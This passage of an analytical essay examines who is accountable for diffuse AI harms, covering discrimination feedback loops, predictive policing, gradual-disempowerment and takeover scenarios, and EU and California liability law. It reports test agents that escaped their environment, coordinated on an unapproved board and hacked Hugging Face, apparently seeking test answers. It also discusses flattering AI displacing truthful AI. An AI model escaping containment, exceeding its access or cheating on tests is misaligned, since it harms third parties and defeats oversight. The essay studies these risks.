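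A small model makes it easier to see who could stop this. All its numbers are invented. Let *u* be the unemployment rate in the affected group and *a* the share of the group whom police arrest in a year:

*u* = 0.05 + *k·a*

*a* = 0.02 + *m·u*

Here *k* is the strength of employers' screening, and *m* is the combined effect of policing and crime. Substituting the second equation into the first gives *u* = (0.05 + 0.02*k*) / (1 − *km*). If *m* is 0.3 and employers don't screen (*k* = 0), unemployment is 5% and the arrest rate is 3.5%. If *k* is 2 instead, unemployment first rises to 12%, which raises the arrest rate to 5.6%, which raises unemployment to 16.2%, and so on until unemployment settles at 22.5%.

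If one employer that does 1% of the screening stops, unemployment falls only to about 22.1%. If all employers halve their screening, it falls to 10%. A conscientious employer could therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would barely change the rate. But in a workforce of a million, the difference is about 4,300 jobs, a lot of harm for one employer to cause. A court also cannot divide up the harm by the difference each employer made, because a hundred employers of this size would account for about 0.43 percentage points each, or 43 in total, but screening adds only 17.5.

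One police force may cover the whole area, so it would have far more influence than any one employer. Halving *m* would lower unemployment to about 12.9% even if no employer changed anything, although the police control only part of *m* because crime also contributes to it.

The story is not obviously Type 1. A single team of scientists created the algorithm, and others put it to a use the team may not have expected. One of the paper's examples of Type 2 is the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype". The story is Type 1 only if the first question in the tree covers who *uses* the technology as well as who created it, and Critch and Russell's wording varies on whether it does.

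### Feedback loops in real policing software

The policing half of the loop has some support outside fiction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends officers to places where police have recorded crime before. The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, with a colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

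When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the software never detects that the areas are alike. When one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second. This happens because the software receives no data from places where it doesn't send anyone.

Most police forces also record crimes that residents report. Ensign and colleagues proved that these reports weaken the effect without removing it. Under their formula, the size of the effect depends heavily on how much weight reports carry in the data. For the same two areas, the safer one should get 47.6% of visits. If reports match the true crime rates and carry half the weight, it gets 46.4%. If they carry a tenth of the weight, it gets about 38%, and at a hundredth, only 9%. The danger is therefore greatest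 for offences that residents seldom report.

Drug crime is plausibly one of these. Ensign and colleagues describe a simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol, a commercial program that several US cities used, on police records from Oakland and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use from public health data. PredPol kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved further from the estimated crime rate. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) reports that these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, and predicts that hiring tools trained on past decisions will also create runaway loops.

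This is good evidence that such loops can arise, though it comes from mathematics and simulation and doesn't measure what happened to residents. It is poor evidence for Type 1, because a police department chooses its software and can be held accountable for it, and Ensign and colleagues found a way to adjust the software's input data to prevent a runaway loop. In Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, the loop also runs through thousands of employers, and no single employer could make a similar fix.

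### The Production Web, revised

Critch and Russell use their second story to argue that all of humanity could lose power the way one group does in the first. The second story retells Critch's Production Web, in which automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. The paper does not cite Critch's 2021 essay or use the term "robust agent-agnostic process", although competitive pressure still causes the events in the story.

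In the 2021 version, each company roughly maximised production, whereas in the 2023 version the companies pursue a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano, who had asked why any company would maximise production against its shareholders' wishes, because nobody chose the goal and the software picked it up from how managers already behaved. But managers also want food and clean air for themselves and their families. Software that learned their desire for market share but missed this would be badly misaligned, which was Christiano's complaint about the original.

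The ending is also less final than in the 2021 version, where humanity died out. People now face a collective decision about when and how to physically stop the companies. At best, they succeed and endure decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight a war with the companies or die before they can organise a defence. This makes the story more useful for policy, because the harm a shutdown would cause grows the longer people wait, and someone could in principle track it.

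Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco companies, which interfered with regulation for years, to show that people can lose control of an industry they built. Those examples would fit better under willful indifference, since particular companies did the interfering. Their comparison with acacia ants illustrates the loss of control better. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the tree.

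### Can a leftover class guide action?

Type 1 covers a market crash that lasted minutes, a loop of discrimination that takes years and the end of humanity. In all three, the harm comes from several systems or organisations interacting, so an inspector who tested each one separately could miss it. Knowing this helps people look for new risks, which meets half of Critch and Russell's own standard, but it helps much less with recommending interventions. For example, a five-second trading pause was enough to stop the E-Mini's fall, but a pause would not help job applicants who face discrimination.

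Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 classifications for *The AI Risk Repository*, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They gave "Diffusion of responsibility" as an example of a high-level category that does not map onto narrower ones such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". Partly for this reason, they built two classification systems. One sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The other sorts them into seven subject areas with 24 subdivisions.

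Neither system has a category for harm with no accountable party. The flash crash would fit under "multi-agent risks", Self-Fulfilling Pessimism under "unfair discrimination", and the Production Web perhaps under "competitive dynamics" or "loss of human agency". Those headings are more helpful than Type 1 to someone who has to write a rule. However, Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 5% of the documents they reviewed. Critch and Russell had similarly complained that most research papers on societal-scale and existential risks focused on a single misaligned system.

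### Three remedies

Critch and Russell first propose regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. They give the example of lead in food, which a diner wouldn't notice in one meal but which damages mental health over time. The US Food and Drug Administration protects people from it by requiring tests and legible records. An equivalent for algorithms would need a standard way to describe and classify them, perhaps based on the diagrams that software engineers already use for IT systems. It might also need thresholds. In 2023, Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, suggested that companies report training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. The regulation would have to apply widely, since strict rules in one place may only change where harmful algorithms run.

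Product testing would not be enough for Type 1. The fund's selling algorithm did what its users had set it to do, and the harm came from how other programs responded. Critch and Russell accept that audits of individual companies won't detect this, so they also want one or more institutions to oversee the whole "algorithmic economy". These institutions would look for harmful patterns that no single company could notice or would have a duty to prevent, and would keep checking whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the system. Companies would have to report their use of computing and communications, much as they now report on money or controlled substances. Critch and Russell leave open whether the reports should go to the public, governments, an international body or a professional organisation.

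The flash crash suggests how hard this would be. Two regulators with legal powers and detailed trading records took nearly five months to explain about half an hour of trading, and the exchange still disputed their explanation. An overseer of the world economy would have less complete data and would need to finish its analysis before the harm became irreversible. But an overseer with real authority would also change who is accountable, because it would be responsible for noticing the harm, like the overseers Thompson wanted inside organisations.

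Such an overseer would need methods that don't exist yet, so Critch and Russell call for a new technical discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They suggest starting with simplified mathematical models of the settings in which algorithms operate. The unemployment model above is a very crude example. Its results depend almost entirely on *k* and *m*, so anyone building a serious version would first need to measure them, using data that employers and police forces would have to provide.

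## Gradual loss of human control, and who answers for AI agents (2024 to 2026)

In October 2024, Critch published much gloomier odds than those of 2021, putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He attributed the other 50 to a slower process that begins after people have survived the arrival of AGI. In this scenario, companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain each other without humans, and then pollution, exhausted resources or war kills everyone. Critch placed most of this second risk in the 2030s, with the last deaths in the 2040s. Like the 2021 figures, these are personal forecasts without a published model.

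The slower process resembles the Production Web, but more of the people involved take part willingly. In 2021, Critch imagined company boards that each wished the others would stop. By 2024, he expected between 1 and 10% of people to knowingly tolerate the change and gain power from it until they too died. He called their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He guessed, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, that more than 1% of developers, and perhaps 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. This is weak evidence about what powerful people would do, because someone who says in conversation that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may not act on it. One reader also pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. That reader expected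 them to find it harder to agree that the danger was real and what to do about it.

Harm that people willingly accept still belongs in Type 1 as long as those people are spread across many companies, because TASRA's decision tree then never reaches the question about intent. In a single company, the same conduct would be willful indifference, or something worse if the owners wanted humanity replaced. On the legal scale of mental states, the participants would be at least reckless, and anyone certain of the outcome would have oblique intent, so thousands of people could be to blame for a Type 1 harm. Critch also expected successionists with different motives to form temporary alliances. The more such an alliance resembled a single organisation, the weaker the case for Type 1 would be.

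### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including David Krueger, argue that people could lose power without anyone wanting that to happen. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

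Their example is a cup of coffee. Customers can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and customers have money mainly because they can also do useful work. Labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, strikes lose their force, wages shrink, and so does the consumer spending that guides what companies produce.

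In the terms of Critch's 2021 essay, the need for workers is a control loop that protects people. A government that lets its population starve soon has less to tax, so it has a reason to change course. Automation removes this loop but leaves competition in place. Competition drove the Production Web scenario, but the scenario did not explain why competition had been tolerable for people until then.

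The paper also bears on Carl Shulman's objection that governments would step in. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, while the companies can spend those profits to influence policy and public opinion. The institutions that might have restrained the economy would be becoming less dependent on people at the same time as the economy was.

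People could live comfortably in a booming economy while deciding less and less of what it does, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. The Production Web ends in absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment would be harder to take to court, because someone who has lost influence but earns more has no obvious injury to sue over.

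### Misalignment, or a few powerful people?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubted the economic step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If machines take over all the work and cannot own anything, the owners receive all 100. Total human income is the same, but everyone who lived on wages now depends on shares or on the state. Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding extreme power. He guessed that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as those outcomes. Like Shulman, he expected the leaders of a few countries and companies to have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to listen to them.

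Kulveit replied that income from property is only as safe as the state that enforces ownership. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. A co-author answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

Kulveit also questioned whether the people at the top of an institution control it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent. If a government's AI systems served the institution and not its leaders, presidents and ministers could end up in the same position. Another commenter objected that kings lost power through violence. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered those executions. The commenter argued that this is more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control. Davidson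 asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals.

Part of this dispute is about the word "alignment". A co-author expected competition to stop companies from using alignment methods that worked but made their systems slower or weaker. Misaligned AI would then be widespread even though the technical problem had been solved, which fits both Davidson's first condition and the paper's thesis. Davidson also tried to construct a scenario without misalignment, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering truthful AI, and eventually even the leaders get no warning. He found this "more convincing than I'd expected" but still didn't think it likely.

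His two outcomes differ in who would be responsible. If a few owners and officials end up with all the power, they are clearly the ones who should answer for it, though there may be no court strong enough to make them. If misaligned systems from many companies take over gradually, the harm can still be Type 1, because knowing that each system is misaligned does not show which company is primarily responsible.

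The story begins with people handing decisions to software and supervising it less. At the start of 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had delegated only a small share of economic choices, mainly in product recommendation, trading and logistics. Eighteen months later, AI companies themselves were leaving large numbers of agents to work for days at a time. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction. The story's later steps would appear in national accounts as a lasting fall in labour's share of income. In the United States, that share has stayed near 60% for over a century.

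### One company, many agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to California's legal complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents seemed to be looking for the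 answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

The incident is not Type 1, even though there were seven hundred attackers, because TASRA's first question is about the people and institutions behind a technology, and a single company was running all of these agents. The incident was also too small to count as societal-scale harm. A similar escape that shut down hospitals across a country would have been "worse than expected" if OpenAI had foreseen no substantial risk, and willful indifference if it had foreseen one and carried on.

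California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his allegations describe something closer to willful indifference. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control, though it acknowledged more than 80 to investigators.

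In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported the response of OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If every lab has identified it, that is some evidence for a structural explanation, since competing labs would be taking similar risks under similar pressure. But it is a poor defence, because each lab can foresee a danger it has identified, and Thompson would reject it for the same reason as "someone else would have done it".

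Bonta's claims rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. Public nuisance law is well suited to widespread harm because the state can act for everyone at risk. The state must still identify a defendant whose conduct created the nuisance, which was easy in this case. If 700 people had each owned one of the agents, Bonta would have had a much harder case.

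### Three laws and what they reach

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026, before the break-in, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued for damages, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill (AB 316), describes it as a simple guardrail that would hold up as the technology changed.

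However, the section creates no new right to sue. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the systems of a thousand companies caused harm together, each company would probably make these arguments.

The European Union has gone further for consumer products with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Victims must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they needn't show that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely, although the manufacturer can rebut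 the presumption.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company builds a care robot using another company's navigation software, and defects in both the robot and the software cause it to injure a patient. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can then pursue the other for a share. Neither company can reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a third party also contributed to the injury.

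Joint liability helps a victim who faces several liable companies, but it doesn't make any of them liable in the first place. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Applied to several kinds of harm, the two laws give these results:

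| Harm | EU Product Liability Directive | California's section 1714.46 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A care robot injures a patient because of defects in two companies' products | Covers the injury, and the patient can claim all of it from either company | Neither company can plead that the AI acted on its own, but each can point to the other's fault |
| One company's test agents copy another company's files | Does not compensate companies | The agents' owner cannot plead that they acted on their own |
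| Hundreds of employers' screening programs keep an innocent applicant out of work | Does not cover lost wages, unless they follow from an injury or other covered damage | Each employer can still argue that its own refusal didn't cause the harm |
| Trading programs that all work as designed crash a market | Does not cover investors' losses | Each owner can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the crash |

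The European Commission proposed a third law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. Courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The directive would have made it easier to connect fault to damage, which might have helped the job applicant in the table if an employer had been negligent, but it would have done little where nobody was at fault.

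The Hugging Face break-in revived the argument, and in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. That would matter because, under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed a product on the market or put it into service. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

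### When every program works

Suppose a hundred hospitals use purchasing agents from different companies, and a wholesaler uses an agent to set prices. The wholesaler's agent raises the price of a medicine when stocks run low. The hospitals' agents order early when a price is rising, which is sensible for any one hospital. One week, a small price rise sets off early orders, which lower stocks and push the price up again. The medicine runs out, and a patient at a hospital outside this group dies.

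*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains why a lawyer for the patient's family would struggle. It argues that a failure that spreads through well-behaved agents has no proximate cause of the kind tort law requires. If agents collude without anyone's instruction, there is no intent to attribute. If every component works within its specification, a claim about a defective component doesn't fit either. Some harms are visible only in statistics, so no individual case supports a claim.

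The family would have one promising argument in Europe. Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A purchasing agent that ignores how a pricing agent will respond might therefore be defective even if it works as its maker intended. The argument is weaker when the systems are less connected. The hospitals' agents affect one another only through the price, and it isn't clear that a court would count this as using them together.

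Courts also have ways of dealing with causes they can't separate. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that they may fall back on joint and several liability, which lets a victim sue any one of the parties for the full harm. The patient's family would then not have to divide the damage among a hundred hospitals, but they would still need grounds for holding a hospital liable. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would provide those grounds, and in 2020 the European Parliament called for applying it to operators of high-risk AI. Harm from faultless systems therefore escapes liability partly because legislators have chosen rules that require a fault or a defect.

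A customer injured by a firm does not have to work out which employee made the mistake, because company law treats the firm as a single legal person. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar legal and technical structures for groups of AI agents. This could work for agents that companies deploy together under a contract. But the hospitals and the wholesaler never agreed to form a group, so a legislator would first have to decide which of them belonged to it.

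*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) is more pessimistic and offers an impossibility theorem about groups of humans and AI agents. It starts from the claim that every accountability framework in history has assumed at least one identifiable agent who contributed enough to the outcome and knew enough to bear responsibility. That claim is too sweeping, since strict liability can make an owner pay for a harm the owner knew nothing about. The theorem also assumes that responsibility must be fully allocated for every type of outcome. For harm that individual fault doesn't cover, Thompson proposed appointing overseers in advance.

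Companies can't easily do this on their own. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no single operator can stop a failure spreading through shared infrastructure, and companies tend not to tell each other about incidents they discover internally. In the medicine shortage, each hospital would see only its own orders.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks and say who is responsible for addressing them. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged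 users and the general public to be the most vulnerable.

"Responsibility" here combined an actor's ability to address a risk, its obligation to do so and its causal influence on the harm. A regulator could score highly on the first two without having caused any harm, so the ratings mostly concern who should prevent it. They don't establish who should pay for it afterwards or who would deserve blame.

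The panel rated the structural risk, competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems, as severe as any other risk on the list, with a mean score of 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

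One panellist, quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, thought governance actors had "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies". On this view, a health regulator in the medicine shortage might have a duty to monitor stocks across all the hospitals and the power to suspend automatic orders. The regulator could then be accountable for missing the warning signs, even if a court found nothing wrong with any hospital's software.
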